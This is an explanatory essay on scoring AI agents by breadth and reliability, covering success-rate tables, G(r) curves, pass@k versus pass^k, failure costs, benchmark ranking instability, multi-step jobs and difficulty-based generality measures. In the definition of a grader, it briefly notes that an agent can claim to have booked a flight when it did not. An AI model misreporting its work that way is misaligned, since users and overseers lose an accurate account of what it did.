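# Breadth of Coverage and Depth of Reliability as Measures of AI Generality

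## What it means to score an AI agent by breadth or by reliability

An AI agent is an AI model and the software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, over many steps. Researchers and companies score agents mainly by breadth and reliability. Breadth is the share of a stated set of tasks that an agent can do. Reliability is how dependably an agent succeeds on the tasks it is meant to do. The two scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders, and people cite both when arguing about how capable or general AI has become.

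Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. An office agent accepts any request, from drafting contracts to booking travel, but gets many of them wrong. A refund agent handles only refunds and changes of address, and almost never makes a mistake. Before judging which is more capable, a manager must decide which tasks count and how often an agent must succeed at a task for that task to count as done. Companies face this choice now, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to their adoption.

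### Agents, tasks and benchmarks

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The description in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fits both: developers give a model tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, connect them with code called scaffolding, and set the system to pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language. The same model with different scaffolding is therefore a different agent, so a score applies to the model and its scaffolding together.

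Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers useful terms for testing. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial, or run, is one attempt at a task. A grader is a program, a person or another AI model that checks the result. In a flight-booking task, the grader should look for a reservation in the database, because an agent can say it booked a flight when it did not. A task set is a collection of tasks, and a benchmark is a task set with fixed graders and testing conditions, so that people can compare agents on equal terms.

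Most public leaderboards rank agents by one outcome score, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. For example, SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, scores an agent by the percentage of issues it resolves. This single percentage omits much of the detail in the raw results.

### The results table

Agents vary from run to run, so a careful tester runs each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, record each run as a success or a failure and give every task its own probability of success for the agent under test. With "declined" as a third possible entry, the results for an imaginary office agent might look like this:

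| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Success rate, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an order | success | success | success | success | success | 100% |
| Change a delivery address | success | success | failure | success | success | 80% |
| Reconcile two invoices | failure | success | failure | failure | success | 40% |
| Draft a supplier contract | failure | failure | failure | success | failure | 20% |
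| Book a multi-stop trip | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0% |
| Approve a loan | declined | declined | declined | declined | declined | 0% |

The last column holds the per-task success rate, p, which is how often the agent succeeds when someone runs that one task many times. The other measures summarise the whole table:

| Measure | How to calculate it | This agent |
|---|---|---|
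| Attempt rate | runs not declined ÷ all runs | 25 of 30, or 83% |
| Completion rate | successes ÷ all runs | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | successes ÷ runs not declined | 12 of 25, or 48% |
| Breadth at 20% reliability, G(0.2) | tasks with p of at least 20% ÷ all tasks | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Breadth at 80% reliability, G(0.8) | tasks with p of at least 80% ÷ all tasks | 2 of 6, or 33% |
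| Breadth at 100% reliability, G(1) | tasks with p of 100% ÷ all tasks | 1 of 6, or 17% |

Breadth at reliability r, written G(r), is the share of tasks on which an agent's success rate is at least r. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for language models solving mathematics problems. When r is low, G(r) is the share of tasks the agent can do at least occasionally, and when r is high, it is the share the agent has mastered. The ranking of agents with equal average scores can change as r rises.

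One agent has produced six headline figures between 17% and 83%, all of them correct. It attempts five of the six tasks, can sometimes do four, and does two dependably, if "dependably" means four times in five. Someone who says "the agent can handle office work" could be relying on any of these three claims. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice to developers. Tests of new capability should start with a low pass rate, and once the agent passes them regularly, they can join a suite whose pass rate should stay near 100%. Tests that first measured "Can we do this at all?" then measure "Can we still do this ..."

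*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses "completion" differently, counting a run as complete if the agent finishes at all and scoring the quality of the result separately. Even by this low standard, 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task completed in some runs but not in others, with a range of 18% to 72% across the four tasks. A tester who ran each combination only once would have missed this inconsistency.

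Five runs are still few. By the binomial formula, an agent whose true success rate on a task is 60% will succeed in four or five of five runs about a third of the time, and so appear to succeed at least 80% of the time. Showing that an agent is highly reliable therefore takes many more runs than showing that it can do a task occasionally, for which one success is enough if the grader is sound and the agent did not guess.

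### Two meanings of reliability

In its plain sense, reliability means a success rate p close to 100% on the tasks the agent is meant to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) defines it more broadly, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated, and a robust one still performs well when the wording or the tools change. A predictable agent's stated confidence matches its results, and a safe one does little harm when it fails.

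The Princeton group designed these measures to be independent of the success rate. Its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The office agent therefore gets full marks both for the trip it never books and for the refund it never gets wrong. Consistent failure is easier to supervise than occasional success, because a manager can stop assigning trips but has to check every invoice if the agent gets only two in five right.

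*New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes how often an agent fails from how it fails. They also consider the objection that how an agent fails might stop mattering once failures are rare enough. They answer that, for unsupervised work with high stakes, this would require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach them. This forecast could turn out wrong without affecting the distinction.

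*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats an agent as having behaved reliably if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. On this view, if the office agent was right to refuse the loan decision, its five refusals would count as successes and its score would rise from 40% to 57%.

Reliability can also describe the test rather than the agent, and a test can be very reliable even when the agent it measures is erratic. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, examines whether a test supports the conclusions people draw from it, for instance whether a leaderboard would keep its order under different tasks or scaffolding. The paper estimates that when too little variety in scaffolding is the main source of doubt, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would improve the reliability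 of a model ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Two positions on what to measure

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a recent case for breadth. It argues that evaluation should rest on generality, which it defines as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. If f(t) is the model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1, generality is the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from that distribution. The paper criticizes the habit of testing for "intelligence" with a few special puzzles. It compares models on ARC, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and finds that a model with a higher score on one does not necessarily have a higher score on the other.

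Dhar and colleagues illustrate the argument with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot excels at both but fails at polo. Another tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quality serves all three sports. Only the third, who optimises across all the sports, succeeds. The example partly assumes its conclusion, since polo was on the list from the start. The practical argument is better, because tasks change after deployment and a system fitted closely to earlier tasks tends to be brittle and costly to maintain. Dhar and colleagues do care about dependability, and their conclusion asks for "breadth and consistency". But their basic definition is an average, which alone cannot distinguish an agent that succeeds some of the time on every task from one that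 succeeds reliably on half of them.

An older case for narrow testing comes from Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024). *Benchmarks as Microscopes* called for "model metrology", a new discipline whose practitioners would build tests of language models for particular uses. It argued that good tests stay within a concrete task whose limits an expert can describe, generate fresh examples so that models cannot memorise the answers, and are easy for customers to adapt. Its example is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In laboratory puzzles about which food to take first, wrasse found the best solution faster than chimpanzees did. Someone building a robot wrasse would need to test it on such choices, but not on arithmetic.

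Their commercial example is Air Canada, which had to pay a customer a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised but its policy did not allow. High scores on general benchmarks would not have predicted that failure. A narrow test might have, by having another language model play a prankster, a bargain hunter and a stranded traveller, and checking every reply against the airline's written rules. The models in the 2024 paper are long out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on them. The weakness of narrow testing is the amount of work it takes, because there are innumerable uses and each needs its own test. Saxon and colleagues acknowledge this and wonder whether a collection of narrow tests could ever be large enough to satisfy critics.

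Both groups reject scores for abstract intelligence and want tests that predict performance in use. They disagree about how much anyone can know about that use in advance. An airline that can list its refund rules has good reason to test an agent thoroughly on those rules. A firm buying one assistant for a thousand employees cannot list what they will ask for, so a broad sample of tasks is probably the best evidence it can get.

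### Why both measures depend on the choice of tasks

A breadth score is the fraction of a set of tasks that an agent can do. Nobody has a complete list of everything an agent might do, so every breadth score depends on which tasks someone selects. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, starts from statistics on how people use mobile phones, removes phone-specific categories such as payments, and adds office work. This gives six domains: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management. An agent counts as "general" if it performs well across most or all of them. That standard is reasonable for everyday computing, but meeting it is little evidence that an agent can survey a building or run a laboratory.

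Without such a list, claims of generality are hard to compare. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, describes two household agents that were both called general, one for handling objects and the other for moving around the home. The survey proposes placing every claim within a hierarchy of domains and tasks. Tests must then match the level of the claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that a benchmark for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs to keep some entire tasks hidden from developers, because hidden examples of familiar tasks cannot show whether an agent copes with new ones. Only one of the eight such benchmarks in its sample had hidden tasks in place or planned.

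Reliability also needs a boundary, which engineers call the operational domain, meaning the stated conditions under which a deployed system is designed to work. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from 0 (no ability in any domain) to 5 (every human cognitive task). They put the Go-playing program AlphaGo at 1, Waymo's self-driving car at 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, at 3. But they rate the car above the language model for autonomy because the car can drive without human control. Waymo can support that independence partly because driving is a bounded job. Pan and colleagues think any reliability claim should state its intended users, expected inputs and tools, and they treat the supporting evidence as valid only while those conditions hold.

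An agent's score can change with the choice of tasks to count, even when the agent stays the same. If the office agent's owner says it is meant only for refunds and address changes, its success rate on its intended tasks is 90%, compared with 48% on everything it attempts. If a benchmark designer adds six more tasks that are as easy for it as refunds, G(0.8) rises from 33% to 67%. The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its average is 35% when the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, and 65% when the easier task does.

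Extra runs do not solve this problem. If a tester draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each N times, the variance of the average score is (B + W/N)/M. Here B is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the run-to-run variance of a task with success rate p. More runs per task shrink only the W/N term, while more tasks shrink both. But the formula assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the work that matters, which may not be true of a benchmark assembled by hand or for convenience.

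Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the longest list of tasks to cover, since it roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Any sample from that list is affected by jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities compared with those of people. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, leading systems in 2025 reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but AI performance remained "jagged", with failures on some seemingly simple tasks. Because an agent's abilities don't rise and fall together, the evaluator's choice of tasks strongly affects the result.

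## How the choice of summary number changes which agent ranks first

Two agents can swap ranks when the summary number changes, even if everyone agrees on the list of tasks. Suppose both are given 100 tasks of equal weight. Agent A attempts all of them and succeeds 60% of the time on each. Agent B attempts 40, succeeds 99% of the time on each, and declines the rest. Agent A is like the office agent described earlier, and agent B is like the refund agent.

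| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 100% | 40% | A |
| Mean success over all 100 tasks | 0.60 | 0.396 | A |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 0.60 | 0.99 | B |
| Breadth at 50% reliability, G(0.5) | 100% | 40% | A |
| Breadth at 90% reliability, G(0.9) | 0% | 40% | B |
| At least one success in two runs, pass@2 | 0.84 | 0.40 | A |
| Two successes in two runs, pass^2 | 0.36 | 0.392 | B |
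| Eight successes in eight runs, pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.369 | B |

A's developer can truthfully advertise that A succeeds more often than not on 100 tasks, compared with 40 for B, but B's developer can point out that A does none of the 100 dependably.

### Running the same task again

Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. With two runs, A scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B scores 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.392, so B is ahead. With eight runs, A scores about 0.017 and B about 0.369. Mean success is a fair guide for a person who will run each task once, but a business that runs the same tasks for customers every day should look at the eight-run figure.

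Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, defines pass^k as the average of p^k over tasks. It is easy to raise the average success rate to the power k instead, which for B gives 0.396^8, or about 0.0006, when the right answer is 0.369. For two runs, pass^2 equals the square of the mean success rate plus the variance of p between tasks. A's success rate is the same on every task, so its variance is zero. B's variance is about 0.235, which accounts for more than half of its pass^2. Of two agents with equal means, the one whose success rate varies more between tasks therefore has the higher pass^2.

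Testers also have to estimate p^k from a limited number of runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, use the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of p^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, but that method overestimates p^2 on average.

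Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, has the opposite effect. A's score rises from 0.60 to 0.84 with two runs and 0.94 with three, but B's can never exceed 0.40. This measure suits work where a program can pick out the correct attempt, as software tests sometimes can. It is a poor guide to how a single attempt will go. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which concerns training language models on problems with checkable answers, warns that pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. After training, a model may solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 256.

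When k is very large, guessing also raises pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers could take only 30 values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model without the extra training reached a perfect score.

### What a failure costs

None of these scores includes the harm from a wrong result. Suppose a success scores 1, declining scores 0 and a failure scores −c. A then averages 0.6 − 0.4c per task. B averages 0.396 − 0.004c, because it fails 1% of its runs on 40 of the 100 tasks and declines the other 60. B scores higher when 0.396c is greater than 0.204, that is, when c is above about 0.52.

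| Cost of a failure, c | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| 1.5 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| 5 | −1.400 | 0.376 |

The order therefore changes once a failure does about half as much harm as a success does good. For rough drafts that a writer can discard at a glance, c may be close to zero, and A is the better choice. For refunds sent to the wrong customer, c could easily be above 1.5, and then A is worse than having no agent at all. B remains worth using until c reaches 99. An attempt is worthwhile only when p is above c/(1 + c). Scoring rules for declining are based on the same idea.

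Scoring a declined task as zero is also an assumption. If a person has to take over each declined task and the handover costs 0.2, B loses 0.12 per task on average and the break-even point rises from 0.52 to about 0.82. The comparison also changes if a reviewer checks every result and catches every failure before it does any harm. The company then pays for 100 checks with A and 40 with B, and B wins if one check costs more than about a third of the value of a success. The right summary depends on these costs, which come from the job and can't be found by testing the agent.

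### One curve behind the scores

Most of the rival scores come from the same curve, which shows breadth, G(r), at every level of reliability r. Above r = 0, A's curve stays at 100% until r reaches 0.6 and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 40% until r reaches 0.99.

The area under the curve equals mean success. A task with success rate p counts towards G(r) exactly when r is at most p, so it contributes a strip of length p. Averaging these strips over all tasks gives the mean of p. The area is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 for B, matching the table.

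Pass^k is a weighted area under the same curve. By calculus, p^k is the integral of k·r^(k−1) from 0 to p. Averaging over tasks gives

pass^k = ∫₀¹ k·r^(k−1)·G(r) dr.

The weight k·r^(k−1) grows with r, so success at high reliability counts for more. With k = 8, half of the weight lies above r = 0.917. Only 1.7% lies below 0.6, and only that part can count toward A's score.

Dragoi and colleagues derived the matching formula for pass@k, which weights each r by k·(1−r)^(k−1). With k = 8, half of the total weight lies below r = 0.083, so an agent gets most of the available credit for a task even if it succeeds only occasionally. With k = 1, both formulas weight every r equally and so reduce to mean success.

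As a compromise, Liu and colleagues use a summary score that averages a closely related curve over only its upper half, from r = 0.5 to r = 1. Averaging G(r) over the same range gives A 0.20 and B 0.392, so B ranks first even though A has the larger area overall.

Researchers who train game-playing programs already used curves of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended plotting the share of runs above each score, and noted that the area under such a plot is the mean. G(r) puts reliability on the horizontal axis instead of the game scores used in the older plots.

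### When the curves cross and when they do not

If one agent's curve is at or above another's at every r, that agent scores at least as well on G(r) at any threshold, on mean success, on pass@k and on pass^k, because each measure is a weighted sum of the curve's values, with no negative weights. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, a term that *CoDreamer* (2024) applies to the game-score version. When tasks have equal weight, dominance is easy to check by sorting each agent's success rates from highest to lowest and comparing the two lists line by line. The dominant agent must have an equal or higher rate on every line, though it may still do worse on particular tasks.

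An agent whose curve dominates another's can still rank below it on other measures. Suppose agent C matches B on B's 40 tasks and succeeds half the time on the 60 that B declines. C's curve is never below B's, and its mean success is 0.696 against B's 0.396. But C's accuracy on attempted tasks is 0.696 against B's 0.99, and if a success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts more than 1, B scores higher. The curve can't show this because G(r) assigns zero both to tasks an agent declines and to tasks it always gets wrong, so anyone who publishes the curve should publish the attempt rate next to it.

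The curves of A and B cross at r = 0.6. Below that point A is ahead by an area of 0.36, and above it B is ahead by 0.156. The difference, 0.204, is A's lead in mean success. Any score that puts enough extra weight on the region above 0.6 reverses the order, so which agent ranks first depends on the choice of weights. The curves of real systems cross as well. On a test of integration problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that one training method led another by 66% to 62% at r = 0.2 but trailed it by 49% to 56% at r = 0.8.

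### Giving some tasks more weight

So far each task has counted equally, as on many benchmarks. A company would rather weight tasks by how often they come up or how much money depends on them. G(r) then changes from the share of tasks on which an agent reaches reliability r to those tasks' share of the total weight.

Suppose each of B's 40 tasks comes up three times as often as each of the others. Those tasks then carry 120 of 180 units of weight, or two thirds. A's mean success is still 0.60, since it performs equally well on everything, but B's rises from 0.396 to 0.66, which puts B first. B's mean passes A's once each of B's tasks is about 2.3 times as common as each of the others. If B's tasks are instead half as common as the others, they carry only a quarter of the weight. B's pass^2 then falls to about 0.245, and A ranks first on pass^2, where B led when all tasks were weighted equally.

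Some of the results hold under almost any weighting of the tasks. A doesn't reach 90% on any task, so B leads on G(0.9) as long as its tasks have any weight. A leads on G(0.5) as long as the other 60 tasks have any weight. A buyer would learn more from a report of which conclusions hold under every reasonable set of weights than from a single ranking.

### Broad benchmarks and unstable rankings

Weights matter more as a benchmark becomes more varied. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied this by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They distinguished cardinal benchmarks, which average the scores, from ordinal benchmarks, which rank the models on each task and then combine the rankings.

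Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings disagree as much as random ones would. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce by making changes that ought to be irrelevant. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls all models towards the same chance-level score on that task, which shrinks the gaps between them without altering their order. The effect on the overall average is the same as giving the task less weight. They then used a computer to search for the mix of noise levels that changed the final ranking most.

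Among seven cardinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones were more sensitive. The correlation was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that changed order. GLUE, a fairly uniform set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11% of its pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54%. One of OpenLLM's 100 models moved by about 85 places.

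These are worst cases. The search could leave as few as 1% of a task's answers intact, which nearly deletes the task, and few people would call that change irrelevant. In a more reasonable test, where at least half the answers had to stay intact, the search reversed 13% of OpenLLM's pairs and one model still moved about 45 places, so the ranking still looks fragile.

Ordinal benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that adding an agent can change the order of the others. If an agent earns a win each time it has a higher success rate than another agent on a task, A beats B by 60 wins to 40. Adding agent D, which succeeds 70% of the time on every task, reverses that order even though neither A nor B has changed. D beats A on all 100 tasks, so A stays at 60 wins. B beats D on the 40 tasks it specialises in, so B rises to 80. Zhang and Hardt tested for this effect on eleven ordinal benchmarks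 by ranking the top fifth of models and then adding weaker ones. Diversity and sensitivity again rose together, but less closely, with a correlation of 0.61.

This follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following for every set of votes: produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter complete control, and order any two candidates using only how voters rank those two.

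Because the result covers "every possible set of votes", benchmarks whose rankings follow certain patterns can avoid the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern that guarantees a consistent majority ranking in a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer as voters. In this pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 51 subjects, there were three models where a majority of measures ranked the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Yet in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, every subject had the pattern. A benchmark designer can check for it before publishing an overall ranking.

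### Jobs made of many steps

Reliability also matters within a single run, because most useful jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the job, a twenty-step job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete with a given probability of success. With step accuracy p and success probability s, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 13 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible job ten times longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to working time. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent has a half-life, which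 is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

The agent that ranks first when one task is repeated can rank second when different tasks are chained. B was ahead on pass^2, which repeats the same task. But if a job consists of two steps drawn at random from the 100 tasks, A completes it with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.396², or about 0.157, because B usually meets a step that it declines. If every step falls within B's 40 tasks, B completes a five-step job 95% of the time, compared with 8% for A. A specialist is therefore a good choice for a long process only if every step is within its speciality.

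The independence assumption often fails, and actual success rates can be higher or lower than it predicts. An agent may notice and fix its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but fixes four fifths of those errors in time, its effective accuracy is 99% per step, and it completes twenty steps successfully about 82% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence of such repair. It compared failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

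Differences between jobs also raise the success rate above what the simple formula predicts. Suppose half of all jobs have steps that succeed 90% of the time and the other half have steps that never fail. Average step accuracy is still 95%, but about 56% of twenty-step jobs succeed. Zhao proves more generally that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce the same final results as an agent whose risk falls as it works.

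An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models had the same problem, but versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. The formula therefore overestimates how well some models perform, though this weakness may matter less now that reasoning is standard.

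A step can become harder because it belongs to a longer job. Zhao built chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both models are far from the frontier and the task is artificial, but the experiment directly tested the assumption that a step is equally hard in a short job and a long one, and the assumption did not hold, so multiplying accuracies from short tests is a poor substitute for testing the whole job.

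### Whether a gap between developers grows or shrinks

The choice of measure affects trends as well as rankings. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer, whose spending on computing power grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Both improve as chips and algorithms get better, but the leader improves faster. The paper examines whether the gap eventually closes.

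If a score has a ceiling and rises smoothly with computing power, both developers approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero. On a score without a ceiling, the gap usually persists or grows. Given some conditions on how smoothly the score grows, the gap closes only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who could be using the same two models, one expensive and one cheap. The first engineer checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible at each check. Success cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will find less and less difference between the models. The second engineer wants to hand over the longest possible job at an acceptable error rate, and will keep seeing a benefit from the more expensive model.

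The effect is large with the constants used in the paper. Fogelson and colleagues take the growth of the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and start both developers level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Four years later, the gap in 50% time horizon is about 10 hours of human work, and the gap in success on one-hour tasks is about 33 percentage points. After another four years, the time horizon gap has grown to roughly 1,300 hours, while the success gap has shrunk to 7 points. They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the growth rates behind them are already dated. Updating the rates would change when the two gaps diverge but not the direction in which each moves, because the divergence follows from the shape of the two measures.

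Breadth at a fixed reliability, mean success and pass^k all have a ceiling of 100% on a fixed set of tasks, so a gap on any of them should eventually shrink even if the leader's advantage on longer or harder work is growing. Reliability expressed as a percentage also has a ceiling, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that the number of "nines" (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) does not. A government that restricts a rival's access to chips could therefore preserve a lead where ever-longer jobs matter, but would only delay the rival where a fixed level of performance is enough. Even that delay might be valuable, since a gap on a bounded score can widen for years before it starts to close.

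## Measures of generality based on task difficulty

None of the scores compared so far accounts for how hard the tasks are. Agent B's 40 tasks could be the easiest of the 100 or the hardest, and its G(r) curve would look the same. Several researchers have defined generality in ways that use task difficulty, and one of their definitions includes a form of reliability.

### Performance in every possible environment

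Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the widest list of tasks they could define. In their definition, an agent's intelligence is its performance summed over every environment that a computer program can describe, with more weight on simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ with a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much.

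Legg and Hutter's measure is one of breadth, because excelling in one complex environment adds very little to the total. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does extremely well at chess but fails almost everywhere else, so its total is very low. A crude learning program would rank above Deep Blue by keeping a table of which actions brought rewards after each observation and choosing the best one 90% of the time.

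Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations approach the true value without showing how close they are.

The weights are also open to dispute. A program's length depends on its language, and Legg and Hutter accept that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They justify the extra weight on simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects this justification for the formula.

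An environment's complexity doesn't determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They deliberately weight environments by complexity, to favour agents that use Occam's razor well. Their score therefore doesn't measure how difficult a task an agent can manage. Because the score is a weighted sum, it also hides uneven performance, as mean success does.

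### Capability and generality as separate numbers

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe et al., 2021) calls an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. The pocket calculator, an example used earlier in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), shows why this is reasonable. It is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, whereas a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general.

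The measure begins with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To find out whether the successes lie at the easy end, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also calculate M, in which a success counts for more if the task is harder:

M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

From these they define spread, S, and take generality to be 1/S:

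S = √(2M − Ψ²)

An agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty c and fails every harder one has capability c and M = c²/2. Then S = √(c² − c²) = 0, so its generality is infinite. This holds for any c, so a weak agent can be as general as a strong one.

Now suppose an agent succeeds at the same rate, c, at every difficulty from 0 to q. Its capability is cq and M is cq²/2, which gives S = q√(c(1 − c)). If an agent with the same capability succeeds only on the hardest tasks, its spread is √2 times as large, the maximum possible.

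Agents A and B from the earlier comparison show what task difficulty adds. If their 100 tasks are spaced evenly on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, A's curve of success rate against difficulty is flat, because A succeeds 60% of the time on every task. The shape of B's curve depends on where its 40 tasks fall on the scale.

| Agent | Capability | Spread, S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 49.0 |
| B, if its tasks are the 40 easiest | 39.6 | 4.0 |
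| B, if its tasks are spread evenly over the scale | 39.6 | 48.9 |
| B, if its tasks are the 40 hardest | 39.6 | 69.0 |

If B can do the 40 easiest tasks, it is much more general than A by this measure, even though B declines most tasks while A attempts them all and has a higher average. In this case, B is limited by difficulty, as the calculator is. If B can do only the 40 hardest tasks, it is a specialist that can't do any of the easier work.

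Raw spread depends on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. An agent gets +1 if its success curve is a perfect step, 0 if the curve is flat and −1 if it succeeds only on the hardest tasks. The printed formula needs a small correction because it takes the square root of a number that is negative whenever an agent succeeds more often on easier tasks. Taking the square root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign gives the intended scale.

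### Two agents with the same average

Calling an agent general if its scores vary little from task to task would be simpler but can mislead, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show with an example. Two agents each attempt six tasks, and each task has four items marked right or wrong. The first agent scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three. The second scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one and 0 on the last two. Both average 0.625, but the variance between tasks is 0.016 for the first agent and 0.203 for the second, so the first looks more general.

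Taking the difficulty of the tasks into account reverses this judgement. The uneven agent does well on the easy items and fails on the hard ones. The steady agent gets every item from one of four subject areas wrong, so it makes mistakes at every level of difficulty. These mistakes are scattered across the six tasks, which hides its failure in that subject area. With two tasks at each of three levels of difficulty, and each level one unit wide, the uneven agent has a spread of about 0.33 and the steady agent about 1.45.

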